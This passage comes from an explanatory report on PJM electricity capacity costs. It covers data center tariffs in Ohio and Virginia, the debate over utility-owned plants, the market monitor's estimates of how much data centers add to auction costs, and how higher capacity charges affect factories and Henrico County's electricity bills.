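Ohio's exit fee works out much the same as Virginia's, though it looks more generous. An AEP Ohio contract with a four-year build-up lasts 12 years. The customer can leave after nine years by paying the minimum for another three, so it makes 12 years of minimum payments either way.

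Even these contracts may be too short to cover equipment that lasts for decades. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, had urged the state to require 20-year contracts.

### Paying for lines or for power plants

AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, so its minimum payments protect customers from the cost of unused lines and substations. The payments don't cover capacity that PJM buys for a data center that never opens. Dominion owns power plants as well as lines, and its 60% minimum for generation covers part of that risk. A 300-megawatt customer in Virginia would have to pay for at least 180 megawatts of generation.

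Ohio partly addressed the cost of supply in August 2026. Customers there can choose a retail supplier, and the local utility buys power at auction for those who don't. If a large data center suddenly switched back to this default service, it could raise the price for everyone else. Data centers must now give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice before switching back, and the utility will buy their power separately and charge them the full cost, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026).

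The order could also make it easier to assign charges from PJM's backstop procurement, at least for data centers on default service. If a data center buys power from a competing supplier, the charge would go to that supplier, which would have to recover it under its contract with the data center.

Virginia went further on transmission that same month, when the State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion to develop a tariff that charges large users directly for the transmission equipment they need, according to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). The commission acknowledged that the tariff might not cover every case. A line or substation may strengthen the grid for many customers even if one data center triggered the work, which makes it hard to decide how much that data center should pay.

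### What happened to the requests

AEP Ohio said its tariff had cut the new demand it was expecting from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) gives the steps in between:

| Stage | Data center demand (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Expected before the tariff | 30,000 |
| Developers willing to pay for an engineering study | about 13,000 |
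| Developers who signed contracts under the new terms | 5,642 |

The original figure fell by more than half at the first step, when developers had to pay for a study and show that they controlled the site. A study costs at most $100,000, which is very little for a data center developer, so many of the projects that dropped out were probably never serious.

The second step is better evidence that the new terms had an effect. Developers of projects totaling roughly 7,400 megawatts agreed to a study but did not sign once they saw what they would owe. Some may have given up, while others may have moved to a utility with easier terms. If they moved elsewhere in PJM's region, the tariff reduced AEP Ohio's demand but not PJM's.

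The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes that the tariff achieved much. Its president said AEP had never used the 30,000-megawatt figure as a planning forecast and had not changed what it told PJM about future demand. AEP's document for PJM supports the first claim. The company started with about 35,000 megawatts of requests in Ohio, kept only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and then counted 60% of what they had asked for. The fall from 30,000 to 5,642 megawatts therefore did not reduce PJM's forecast by the same amount.

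The manufacturers have also challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. They object to special rules for one industry and say AEP never proved that it faced so much new demand. Their expert witness warned that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also pointed out that AEP had told investors the minimum payments were raising its revenue, as such payments are supposed to do when a customer uses less than it reserved. Whether other customers benefit depends on how regulators treat the extra revenue when they next set rates.

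The tariff also exempts, for now, customers who signed contracts with AEP Ohio before it took effect. Those contracts cover 12,219 megawatts, about 68% of the nearly 18,000 megawatts under contract. For comparison, the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers has recently been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts.

Minimum payments don't stop developers who can afford them. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% to 84 gigawatts in October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. That data center could use about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers now use at their peak. Its effect on PJM's shortage will depend on when it opens and how much new capacity comes with it.

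Dominion has no comparable before-and-after result because GS-5 has not started. The 14-year contracts apply only to customers who sign and begin service from January 2027, so developers had a reason to finish their agreements earlier.

### Other states and Pennsylvania's permits

Regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have also approved large-load tariffs for AEP's utilities, Utility Dive reported. If neighboring states have similar terms, developers have less reason to move a project to avoid them.

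In April 2026 Stephen DeFrank, the chair of Pennsylvania's utility commission, told state senators that the commission would soon finalize a model tariff that utilities could use. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) proposed a threshold of 50 megawatts for one customer, or 100 for several accounts at the same site, which is higher than in Ohio or Virginia. A 40-megawatt data center would face special terms from AEP Ohio but fall below Pennsylvania's proposed threshold.

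Pennsylvania also offers preferential treatment in permitting to projects larger than 25 megawatts if their developers commit to the state's new standards for data centers, under an executive order described in *Pennsylvania dangles permitting carrot for data centers that bring their own power* (Howland, 2026). Unlike a tariff, this could encourage a developer to arrange new capacity before a utility signs a contract. But faster permits do little to help a developer whose main problem is a three-year wait for turbines.

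### Utilities that want power plants again

In the late 1990s, Pennsylvania and several other states separated electricity generation from delivery so that independent companies would compete to build plants, and their investors, rather than utility customers, would lose money on unneeded ones. According to the R Street Institute, utilities in these states now cite PJM's auction results as their main argument for owning plants again.

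Three companies show how far this has got:

- **Exelon**, which owns ComEd and other utilities, split from the power producer Constellation four years ago. In October 2026 it was pressing for a larger role in generation, and one of its executives saw a possible return to regulated plants, according to Patel (2026), in *Exelon Executive Sees Potential Return to Regulated Generation to Meet Soaring Demand*.
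- **PSEG**, a New Jersey utility company, was "encouraged" by possible changes to the utility business model in its state, its chief executive said in August. Howland (2026), in *PSEG offers data center supply proposals in PJM’s bilateral contracting process*, reported that it was also offering to supply data centers under direct contracts.
- **PPL**, which owns a Pennsylvania utility, has a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. By August it had secured 5 gigawatts of gas turbines for data centers in the state, according to Howland (2026), in *PPL-Blackstone joint venture secures 5 GW of gas turbines for data centers*.

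PPL's venture already had equipment, while Exelon and PSEG were still discussing possible changes. At the 79% rating of PJM's reference turbine, 5 gigawatts of turbines would count as about 3,950 megawatts of accredited capacity. That is more than half of the July shortfall, but the turbines are meant for data centers. If they serve projects not yet in PJM's forecast, most of their capacity will go toward that additional demand and do little to close the existing gap.

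The best argument for utility ownership is that the plants are more likely to get built. PJM's capacity price may be too low or too unpredictable for an independent developer to build, but a utility with its regulator's approval can recover the cost from customers over the life of the plant. Lenders take less risk, so the utility can usually borrow more cheaply.

But customers take on the risk that investors would otherwise carry. Suppose a utility builds a 400-megawatt gas plant, which counts as 316 accredited megawatts, and it needs $500 per megawatt-day from the capacity market to cover its costs. If the auction price is $325, customers have to make up the difference:

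316 × ($500 − $325) × 365 ≈ $20.2 million a year

If the price rises to $600, they gain about $11.5 million. An independent owner would bear the loss or keep the gain. PJM's backstop contracts also expose customers to these price swings, but the contracts end by 2043, and the developer's price is fixed in advance. With a utility-owned plant, customers may also have to pay for construction overruns, and they could still be paying decades later.

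Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved Dominion's proposed gas plant in Chesterfield on the same day it approved GS-5. Customers pay for the plant through a separate charge on their bills, which includes a return for Dominion's shareholders. The commission set Dominion's authorized return on equity at 9.8%. This return gives a utility a financial reason to build a plant even when buying power from someone else would be cheaper.

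Utilities also supply many of the data center forecasts that make the shortage look large. A regulator should check a forecast independently before approving a plant based on it, though utilities don't necessarily inflate their forecasts. After PJM's January revision, R Street suggested that lower forecasts could lead states to reconsider their support for utility-owned plants. The cuts in the autumn strengthen that argument for 2028/29, but less so for the 2030s if the data centers are only delayed.

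Power producers want to keep the competitive system. In *The PJM market is working*, Snitchler (2026) argued for strengthening markets instead of abandoning them. He heads the Electric Power Supply Association, whose members would have to compete with utility-owned plants, but he has a point that such plants could discourage other investment. An independent developer has less reason to build if a utility can add a competing plant and charge its customers for any losses.

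Utility ownership would also not shorten the wait for turbines, transformers and grid connections, so a utility that started a gas plant now would not finish it in time for 2028/29 either. States could get some of the same benefits by having utilities sign long-term contracts with independent developers. Customers would still have to pay for the plant, but the developer could bear the risk of construction overruns.

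The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission has not yet chosen among these options. It published Synapse's study of future shortages in September 2026 but drew no policy conclusions in the accompanying letter. It said the analysis would inform the commission, the legislature, the governor and other states as they decided on "appropriate policy responses". Synapse states that its views are not necessarily the commission's. The study can't show whether utility-owned plants would be the best remedy, because none of its three scenarios tests that policy.

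### More control over PJM, or leaving it

Governors have pushed for more influence over PJM since prices jumped in 2024. In 2025 several sought a say in choosing its board, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, threatened to pull his state out if PJM did not change. In January 2026 the governors joined the White House in calling for the purchase that became the backstop procurement.

A state can't resign from PJM, because PJM's members are companies, not state governments. Pennsylvania would have to persuade or order its utilities to withdraw their transmission lines from PJM's control, and FERC would have to approve the new arrangements. The utilities would then need to join another grid operator or set up a new one to run the grid and plan for enough capacity. Some utility companies operate in several PJM states, so one state's departure could split their networks between two operators.

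Leaving would not cancel existing commitments either. Plants that sold capacity in July would still owe it to PJM for 2028/29. Under PJM's October proposal, electricity suppliers would also remain responsible for their share of the backstop contracts until the contracts end.

The benefits of leaving PJM would depend on the state. Pennsylvania produces more electricity than it uses, but leaving might not let it keep that power or avoid paying for Virginia's data centers. Most of its plants belong to independent companies, which could go on selling to other states if prices there were higher. Virginia depends on imports, and leaving would not give it any more plants or lines. Both states would also lose some of the advantage of a large grid, where areas can supply one another when plants break down.

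The threat to leave may still have helped in negotiations, but states have got specific results by working through FERC. Shapiro's complaint there led to the price collar. PJM and Pennsylvania's utility commission also developed a new demand curve, which PJM called the "first-ever joint PJM/state proposal to FERC" in its review of the year, carried by PA Environment Daily (2026). It was the only one of six proposals to win a supermajority of PJM's members. The curve limited the ordinary capacity price to about $550 per megawatt-day, starting with the July 2026 auction, although the collar overrode that limit.

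Pennsylvania has also sought more control over the forecasts. A state law, Act 45, now requires its utility commission to report on them every year. The first report, by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026), covers efforts with PJM and other states to avoid counting the same project twice. Another law, passed in July 2026, requires data centers to report their energy use to the state each year. It also calls for PJM to give state regulators more information about its forecasts, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*.

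With this information, regulators could compare a data center's electricity use with what its utility predicted. They still can't block a utility's figures or make PJM adopt a lower forecast.

The question of who governs PJM is now partly before FERC, which opened dispute resolution proceedings in August. So far, states have gained more information and more chances to be consulted, but none of the changes described here gives them a veto over PJM's decisions.

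## How much of the cost is due to data centers

Many of these state efforts are based on the view that data centers are raising other customers' costs. The main estimate, from PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes 38% of the charges from the July 2026 auction to data centers ($6.3 billion of $16.4 billion). Across the last four base auctions, it attributes 46% to them ($29.4 billion of $63.6 billion).

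These are reasonable estimates of how much less the auctions would have cost with no data centers and everything else unchanged. But they don't divide the bill among its causes, because other changes could have saved much of the same money. They also don't measure what data centers owe or what other customers will pay.

### How the monitor gets its figures

The monitor removes data centers from PJM's demand forecast, reruns each auction, and compares the total charges with the real ones. It removes both existing data centers and those PJM expects by the delivery year. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts data center demand in the July forecast at 21,470 megawatts, of which 5,034 come from existing data centers and 16,436 from expected growth.

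The estimates for the earlier auctions come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2025) and *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The fourth column of the table shows the actual charges minus these estimates.

| Delivery year | Data center demand in the forecast (megawatts) | Actual charges | Charges without data centers | Difference | Share of actual charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
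| 2025/26 | 7,927 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

### How a little more demand can raise the whole bill

In a hypothetical region, the owners of existing plants offer 900 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-day, and a developer offers a new 60-megawatt plant at $300. For simplicity, the grid operator buys exactly what it needs. Without data centers, the region needs 890 megawatts, so the existing plants are enough and the price is $50. If data centers add 50 megawatts, the operator has to buy 40 megawatts from the new plant, and the price for all 940 megawatts rises to $300.

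| | Without data centers | With data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity bought (megawatts) | 890 | 940 |
| Price per megawatt-day | $50 | $300 |
| Data centers pay each year | nothing | $5.5 million |
| Other customers pay each year | $16.2 million | $97.5 million |

Demand rises by less than 6%, but the total cost rises more than sixfold. The monitor's method would attribute $86.7 million of the total to data centers, about 16 times what the data centers themselves pay. Almost all of that money goes to plants that were already willing to sell for $50. Monitoring Analytics calls the real-world equivalent a "massive wealth transfer".

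The effect in July was less extreme. Data centers make up about 13% of the forecast peak, so if they all open on time and pay the same price as everyone else, they will owe roughly $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. The remaining $4.2 billion of the monitor's $6.3 billion is the increase in other customers' costs. If some of the data centers never open, other customers will have to cover those data centers' share too.

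### Why the share fell to 38%

The July forecast included almost three times as much data center demand as the one for 2025/26, yet the monitor attributed about a third less money to that demand. The main reason is the price collar, which didn't exist when PJM held the 2025/26 auction. Once the price reaches the ceiling, more demand makes the shortage worse but can't raise the price further.

In the hypothetical region, a price ceiling of $200 would keep the new plant out of the auction, so the operator would buy only 900 megawatts, for $65.7 million a year. The cost attributed to data centers would fall from $86.7 million to $49.5 million, but the same data centers would leave the region 40 megawatts short.

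In PJM's simulation of the July auction without the collar, total charges were $29.7 billion. If the charges without data centers stayed at $10.1 billion, data centers would account for $19.6 billion, or 66% of the total. The same calculation with the monitor's own simulations gives 54% for 2026/27 and 62% for 2027/28. The drop in data centers' share from 64% to 38% is therefore mostly due to the limit on prices, and data centers matter at least as much as they did in 2024.

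In October 2025, the monitor predicted that the effect of data centers would increase sharply in the 2028/29 auction because the collar was due to expire, according to Utility Dive. FERC then extended the collar, and the cost the monitor attributed to data centers fell slightly instead.

### What it means to say that data centers caused the cost

The monitor's method would give a similar answer for any group of customers with the same demand. If PJM removed a random 15% of the region's other demand, from homes, shops and factories, instead of the data centers, it would need about as much capacity as it would without the data centers, and the charges would also fall by about $6.3 billion. (Location would make some difference, because data centers are concentrated in a few zones.) So the calculation alone can't show that data centers are more responsible than other customers.

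The better argument for singling out data centers is that their demand grew, while a factory that has used the same amount of power for 20 years did nothing to end the region's surplus. PJM's forecast peak rose by 12,071 megawatts between the 2025/26 and 2028/29 auctions. The data center demand in that forecast rose by 13,543 megawatts, so the forecast for everyone else fell by about 1,500 megawatts.

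That argument is weaker for data centers that have also been running for years. The monitor removes these along with the new ones, but leaving them in would hardly change the total, because data centers not yet built accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, Utility Dive reported.

But this split depends on whether the monitor removes existing or new data centers first. The 2027/28 auction was more than 6,500 megawatts short. If the monitor had removed only the 4,053 megawatts of existing data centers, the region would still have been short, and PJM would have bought the same capacity at the same maximum price. By that calculation, existing data centers add nothing to the cost. If the monitor removes them after the new ones, they account for the remaining $0.3 billion.

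The same problem affects the data centers that utilities dropped from their forecasts this autumn. Removing only those projects would have saved nothing in July, because the price would have stayed at the ceiling even with demand as low as the Jefferies estimate implies. Yet they are part of the 21,470 megawatts to which the monitor attributes $6.3 billion. It therefore makes more sense to attribute the cost to data centers as a group than to apply a price per megawatt to individual projects.

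### Other causes of the same cost

Monitoring Analytics acknowledges that data centers did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. Even without them, the July auction would have cost $10.1 billion. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in the real auction and would be unlikely to have bought more if demand had been lower. The average price would therefore have been at least $200 per megawatt-day, about seven times the main price for 2024/25.

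The monitor's estimate for data centers overlaps with estimates for other causes. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) attributes $5.1 billion of the auction's cost to certain power plants not being counted as supply. Boswall and colleagues attribute $6.7 billion of the same auction's cost to PJM's plant ratings. With the $9.3 billion for data centers, these estimates add up to about $21 billion, more than the auction's total cost of $14.7 billion.

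The estimates can all be correct, because each one changes a single factor and holds the rest constant. When supply barely covers demand, either slightly less demand or slightly more supply is enough to lower the price, so the estimates attribute most of the same savings to different changes.

The effect of accreditation is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what would have replaced PJM's method. Replying to the monitor's first analysis of that auction, PJM (2024) argued that a different approach would have pushed the price to its maximum across the whole region. It also accused the monitor of ignoring some of its own recommendations. The monitor counts PJM's accreditation method among several "arbitrary mechanisms for raising prices".

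State regulators and PJM usually list several causes without putting a dollar figure on each. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission names data centers, electrification, plant retirements and the slow arrival of new plants. PJM blamed the December 2025 shortfall on the surge in data center demand and on global supply chain problems. These explanations are compatible with the view of the monitor, which, according to RTO Insider, said supply would eventually have become tight even without data centers, but slowly enough for the market to respond.

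Boswall and colleagues blame the auction's design more. They criticize its one-year contracts, which start too soon for anyone to build a plant, and say that no other capacity market in the world treats new and existing plants alike. In the invented region, paying $300 only to the new plant and $50 to the others would reduce the total from $102.9 million to $20.8 million, and the cost attributed to data centers from $86.7 million to $4.6 million.

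In the example, about 95% of the attributed cost comes from paying every plant the same price. Separate prices would save less in practice, because owners of existing plants would have a reason to ask for more than $50 if they no longer received the higher price automatically, and some old plants need more than $50 to stay open.

Another difficulty with the reruns is that owners might have made different offers without data centers. Some would probably have closed old plants if prices had stayed low, which would have reduced the savings. But State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) finds that uncertainty about data center growth discourages investment in new plants, so there might also have been more supply without that uncertainty. These effects build up over the years, so the estimate for 2025/26, when prices had only just begun to rise, is probably more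 reliable than the one for July.

### The data center companies' pledge

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data center companies made the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by their energy and infrastructure needs. In doing so, the companies accepted that data centers can raise other people's costs, but they didn't commit to the monitor's figures.

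Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He said "there's only one way" to do it, which is to hold a separate auction for data centers. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to contract for their own new plants first, then use the separate auction for whatever they can't arrange themselves. Howland reported that the firm supported postponing the December auction for the same reason.

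Bowring is right that it isn't enough for a data center to pay its own capacity bill. In the example, the data centers pay their full $5.5 million, and other customers still pay $81 million more than before. However, a company that brings enough new capacity by the time its data center opens can cancel most of the data center's effect on the price, even in the existing auction. This is difficult because a data center can often open years before a new gas plant.

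A separate auction would protect other customers more reliably, but it would not eliminate the cost. Data centers would have to pay whatever it takes to get new plants built, and owners of existing plants would lose much of the extra income they now receive.

### Auction charges and what customers pay

The monitor's $6.3 billion, like the $16.4 billion total, differs from what customers will pay because some suppliers own plants or have contracts at other prices.

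Suppose removing data centers would lower the price from $325 to $200 per megawatt-day. A supplier that needs 100 megawatts and owns no plants would save about $4.6 million a year. If it owned plants that sold 80 megawatts in the same auction, it would also lose about $3.7 million in income, so it would save only $0.9 million. Whether its customers benefit from that income depends on state regulation and on who owns the plants. A fixed-price contract protects customers only until the supplier has to renew it.

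Customers will not start paying for the July auction until June 2028, but they are already paying for earlier ones. From January through July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to capacity charges, equal to 9% of the wholesale price of power, according to Utility Dive. That figure excludes any effect data centers had on transmission costs or on the price of electricity itself.

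## Higher charges for factories and for a Virginia county

A factory in Ohio or Pennsylvania can buy power from a competing supplier, which may bill it separately for capacity. If the factory is responsible for 10 megawatts of accredited capacity, the charge is about $100,100 a month in 2026/27, up from $8,800 two years earlier. At the price set in the July 2026 auction, the charge will be about $98,900 a month from June 2028.

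Capacity prices had much less to do with a widely reported case in Virginia. On 26 June 2026 Henrico County, just outside Richmond, asked its employees to save electricity because its rates were about to rise by 25%. More than two thirds of that increase came from fuel costs.

### From peak hours to a monthly bill

A factory's capacity charge depends on how much power it uses when the whole grid is busiest. In most of PJM's zones, the local utility averages the factory's use over the peak hours of the five summer days with the highest grid demand. That average sets the factory's charge for the delivery year that starts the following June, so its use in summer 2027 will determine what it pays for the capacity that PJM bought in July 2026.

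PJM then adjusts for growth in the zone's demand since that summer and applies a multiplier, 0.9401 for 2028/29, that converts peak demand into accredited capacity.

capacity obligation = average use in the five hours × growth factor × multiplier

monthly charge = capacity obligation × price per megawatt-day × 365 ÷ 12

For an obligation of 10 megawatts, the charge at the 2024/25 price and at the July 2026 price is:

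- 10 × $28.92 × 365 ÷ 12 ≈ $8,800
- 10 × $325 × 365 ÷ 12 ≈ $98,900

Most of the increase came well before the July auction:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly charge for 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $8,800 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $82,100 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $100,100 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $101,400 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $98,900 |

The charge for 2029/30 depends on the auction that opens on 9 December. Under the price limits for that auction, it will be between about $55,300 and $102,800 a month.

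A factory whose use hasn't changed sees a slightly smaller increase than the table suggests, because PJM now measures capacity differently. With no growth adjustment, 10 megawatts of use in the peak hours created an obligation of 10.9 accredited megawatts in 2024/25, but only 9.4 in 2028/29. The monthly charge therefore rises nearly tenfold, from about $9,600 to $92,900, rather than elevenfold.

The growth factor can make a factory pay for data centers that never open. If a zone's forecast were 5% too high because it included such data centers, and PJM didn't correct it in time, the factory's charge would also be 5% higher, or about $4,600 a month in this example.

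Peter Cavan of Unison Energy, which sells on-site power systems, published a lower estimate. He expected the monthly charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported. Dividing his figures by the monthly price of one megawatt gives the obligation he must have assumed:

- $6,000 ÷ $880 ≈ 6.8 megawatts
- $70,000 ÷ $9,885 ≈ 7.1 megawatts

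Cavan's customer therefore seems to be a factory that can draw 10 megawatts but has a capacity obligation of about 7. That is plausible, since few factories run all their equipment at full power in all five hours. Cavan's company benefits if factory owners worry about their bills, but the increase he describes is about right.

### Which factories are hit hardest

For an obligation of 10 megawatts, the annual charge rises by about $1.08 million between 2024/25 and 2028/29. A factory that uses 10 megawatts around the clock consumes 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, so the increase adds about $12 per megawatt-hour. A factory that draws the same power for only one daytime shift, or 2,500 hours a year, consumes 25,000 megawatt-hours. Its cost rises by about $43 per megawatt-hour because it uses much less electricity but is still running when the grid peaks.

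The effect on profits also depends on how much electricity the factory uses per dollar of sales. A company with $50 million in sales and a 4% profit margin earns $2 million a year, so an extra $1.08 million in costs would take more than half of its profit. A company with $500 million in sales and the same margin would lose about 5% of its profit.

An increase of that size could influence where a company expands or which plant it closes, especially if it also has a plant in a state where the utility supplies its own capacity and doesn't pay the auction price. But the increase is not evidence that capacity prices have already closed factories or eliminated jobs. A factory that closes after its power bill rises may also have lost orders or faced higher labor and material costs. Separating these causes would require knowing what the company paid under its own power contract.

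A coalition of manufacturers and consumer groups has also criticized the utilities' forecasts behind the auctions as uncertain, hard to check and possibly too high, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Proposes Non-Capacity Backed Load Arrangements for New Large Loads* (August 2025). The association thought it unclear whether PJM's first plan for cutting power to new data centers would lower capacity prices significantly.

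### Using less power in the right hours

A factory can reduce its capacity charge by using less power in the five peak hours. The record peak of 2 July 2026 will almost certainly be one of them for this year. If a factory used 5 megawatts less in that hour, its five-hour average would fall by 1 megawatt. With no growth adjustment, it would save about $112,700 in 2027/28:

1 × 0.926 × $333.44 × 365 ≈ $112,700

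That is about $22,500 for each megawatt-hour it didn't use. (The saving applies only if the factory cut its use on its own initiative. If PJM called on it as a demand response customer, PJM's rules add the missing demand back.)

Nobody knows which hours will count until the summer is over, so a cautious factory might cut its use by one megawatt for four hours on each of 15 hot afternoons to be fairly sure of catching all five. At the 2027/28 price, it would still save about $1,880 for each of the 60 megawatt-hours it gave up, compared with only about $190 at the 2024/25 price.

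Some factories can take advantage of this more easily than others. A company that grinds stone or fills a cold store can often do the work at night. A glass furnace has to stay hot, and a chemical plant may need days to restart, so a few hours without power could cost more than it saves.

Factories that can't stop during the likely peak hours can use a generator or battery then, which has the same effect on the capacity charge. A generator that also supplies heat can run all year and replace other purchases of power and fuel. But the factory needs permits to run the generator outside emergencies, and it must pay for fuel and repairs. A battery avoids the generator's emissions, but it may run down before the grid reaches its peak.

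A factory could instead sell PJM its ability to cut demand, known as demand response, for roughly the same amount per megawatt. It can't get the full value of both, because PJM bases the amount a customer can offer in summer on its use in the five hours. A factory that has already cut its use in those hours from 10 megawatts to 6 has 4 fewer megawatts to sell.

A factory that cuts its use independently keeps the whole saving, owes no penalty if it decides to keep running, and doesn't have to be ready to cut use during the rest of the year. These advantages may be one reason companies offered less demand response in July.

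### Who pays when a factory cuts its peak

PJM has usually already bought capacity for the next delivery year by the time a factory reduces its summer peak. The total bill stays the same, so other customers pay whatever the factory saves.

Suppose a zone owes for 1,000 megawatts at $325 a day, which comes to $118.6 million a year. A factory accounts for 10 of the 1,000 megawatts and cuts its share to 6:

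| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's yearly charge | $1,186,000 | $715,000 |
| Everyone else's yearly charge | $117,439,000 | $117,910,000 |

The factory saves about $472,000, and everyone else's charge rises by 0.4%. If many factories did the same and the zone's peak fell by 40 megawatts instead of 4, the cost per remaining megawatt would rise by about 4%. Most homes and small shops would pay more because they have no practical way to cut their use at the peak.

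A good argument for letting factories do this is that they use less power when the grid is under strain, and if they keep doing so, PJM can eventually lower its forecast and buy less capacity. But a slightly lower forecast won't reduce the price while it is at its ceiling.

The method counts only summer hours, although the worst shortages are likely to come in winter. A factory can avoid much of its capacity charge by stopping on a few July afternoons, then run at full power on a freezing January morning, when the grid may need the reduction more.

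### What a long contract can do

Many factories sign multi-year supply contracts. Some contracts have a fixed price that includes capacity, while others pass the capacity charge through to the customer. A factory that signed a fixed-price contract in early 2024 may have avoided the June 2025 jump until the contract ended, with its supplier paying the difference.

A new contract offers less protection because suppliers already know the auction price through May 2029 and will include it in any fixed price they offer. They don't know what will replace the price collar in 2030/31, so a contract that runs past May 2030 could protect a factory from a sharp rise in prices. But the supplier will charge for taking that risk, and the factory will have overpaid if reforms lower the price.

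### Henrico County's request

Henrico County has more than 350,000 residents. Its manager, John Vithoulkas, sent the email of 26 June to thousands of employees, including teachers and first responders. According to Gault (2026), in *County With 37 Data Centers Asks Schools to ‘Conserve Electricity’*, it told them that the electricity rate for county and school buildings would rise by 25% from 1 July, at an estimated cost of $5 million over the next fiscal year. "We anticipate more rate increases for electricity in the years ahead," Vithoulkas added.

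Vithoulkas asked staff to switch off lights and computers, adjust their blinds to keep out the sun's heat, unplug unused devices, and avoid space heaters. *Henrico's electric bill is going up by $5M* (Henrico Citizen, 2026) explains that these steps were voluntary, but Fox Business's summary of *Virginia county urges power saving measures amid 25% electricity rate hike* (McGreevy, 2026) said that Vithoulkas "orders strict energy cutbacks".

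The purpose of the email was to save money under the new rates, not to ease a power shortage. It came a week before the July heat wave but applied all year. Vithoulkas wrote that the county could reinvest any savings in staff and services.

Henrico County was already looking for savings. *Henrico's proposed budget prioritizes investments in education, public safety, facilities* (2026), published by the county, set out a $1.4 billion plan with unchanged tax rates. Departments had to find savings equal to 3% of their approved budgets, or $39.8 million. The additional $5 million for electricity was a modest problem in a tight year, at about 0.4% of the total plan.

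The county had expected at least part of the increase. Its schools budgeted $14.6 million for electricity, 17% more than the year before, according to the Henrico Citizen. The education budget also included $3 million for higher utility rates in existing, new and renovated buildings.

Small changes in offices are unlikely to offset the increase. If the bill rises in proportion to the rate, the county would have to use 20% less electricity to keep its costs the same. Vithoulkas estimated that a space heater costs $150 to $300 a year to run, so the county would need to remove at least 16,000 of them to save $5 million.

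### How Virginia's local governments buy electricity

Henrico buys electricity from Dominion through the Virginia Energy Purchasing Governmental Association (VEPGA), rather than choosing among competing suppliers as a factory in Ohio can. VEPGA represents about 170 local governments, school systems and other public bodies. According to *Localities in Dominion Energy Territory to Experience an Overall Rate Increase* (2026), from the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo), VEPGA has existed since 2002 and negotiates multi-year contracts.

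These rates are separate from those that Virginia's State Corporation Commission sets for the homes and businesses Dominion serves. According to the commission's *Final Order* (2025), which set those rates for 2026 and 2027, Dominion had asked for $822 million more in the first year and another $345 million in the second. A large team at the commission spends four to five months examining such a request. VEPGA relied on its own consultants, who reviewed Dominion's figures in February and March 2026.

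Burr and Lord (2026), the association's chair and vice-chair, give its account of the talks in *July 1, 2026-June 30, 2028 VEPGA Contract Overview*. In February they warned members that rates could rise by up to 32%. The final contract raised rates by an average of 24.9% in July 2026, with at least another 12% due in July 2027. Together, the increases would leave rates 37% to 40% above their June 2026 level, depending on which year's rates the 12% refers to. Any further rise in fuel prices would add to that, as would Virginia's return to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which makes power plants pay for their carbon emissions.

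The negotiators reduced the increase in base rates by about $46 million over two years. They also moved more than $54 million in fuel costs from the first year to the second, which delays those charges but doesn't reduce them. Without the delay, the increase in July 2026 would have been about 35%.

### How much of the increase comes from capacity

Burr and Lord divide the first-year increase for all members into two parts:

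| | Increase from July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, including electricity that Dominion buys from PJM | $92 million | 69% |
| Base rates, for Dominion's other costs of providing service | $42 million | 31% |
| Total | $134 million | 100% |

They list the cost of purchased capacity separately only for the second year, when members will begin paying another $12 million. The $42 million may also include some capacity costs, so capacity could account for between 0% and 31% of the first-year increase. Capacity makes up about 18% of the additional costs already planned for July 2027, and the rest is delayed fuel costs.

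Henrico's $5 million is nearly 4% of the $134 million. If the county's share of the new capacity cost is the same, it will pay about $450,000 a year from July 2027. The exact amount depends on how its buildings and streetlights are billed.

The effect is smaller than for the factory partly because Dominion owns power plants and the income from selling their capacity offsets much of what it pays PJM. VEPGA's members still have to help pay for the plants through base rates, whatever happens in the auction.

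The July 2026 auction did not contribute to the increase. PJM published the result more than two weeks after Vithoulkas sent his email, and the auction covers a delivery year that starts one month before VEPGA's contract ends.

Fuel prices rose for other reasons. Burr and Lord say natural gas cost more than expected in 2025, its price jumped during the very cold January of 2026, and the war in Iran raised energy prices further. Dominion passes its fuel costs on without a profit, so the association could negotiate when to pay them but not the total. Dominion originally asked to raise fuel charges by 111%, and even the smaller first-year increase nearly doubled them.

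Gault linked the county's higher bill to its data centers and argued that data centers make power more expensive for everyone nearby. Vithoulkas didn't mention data centers in the email, and Henrico officials privately attributed at least part of the increase to fuel, the Henrico Citizen reported.

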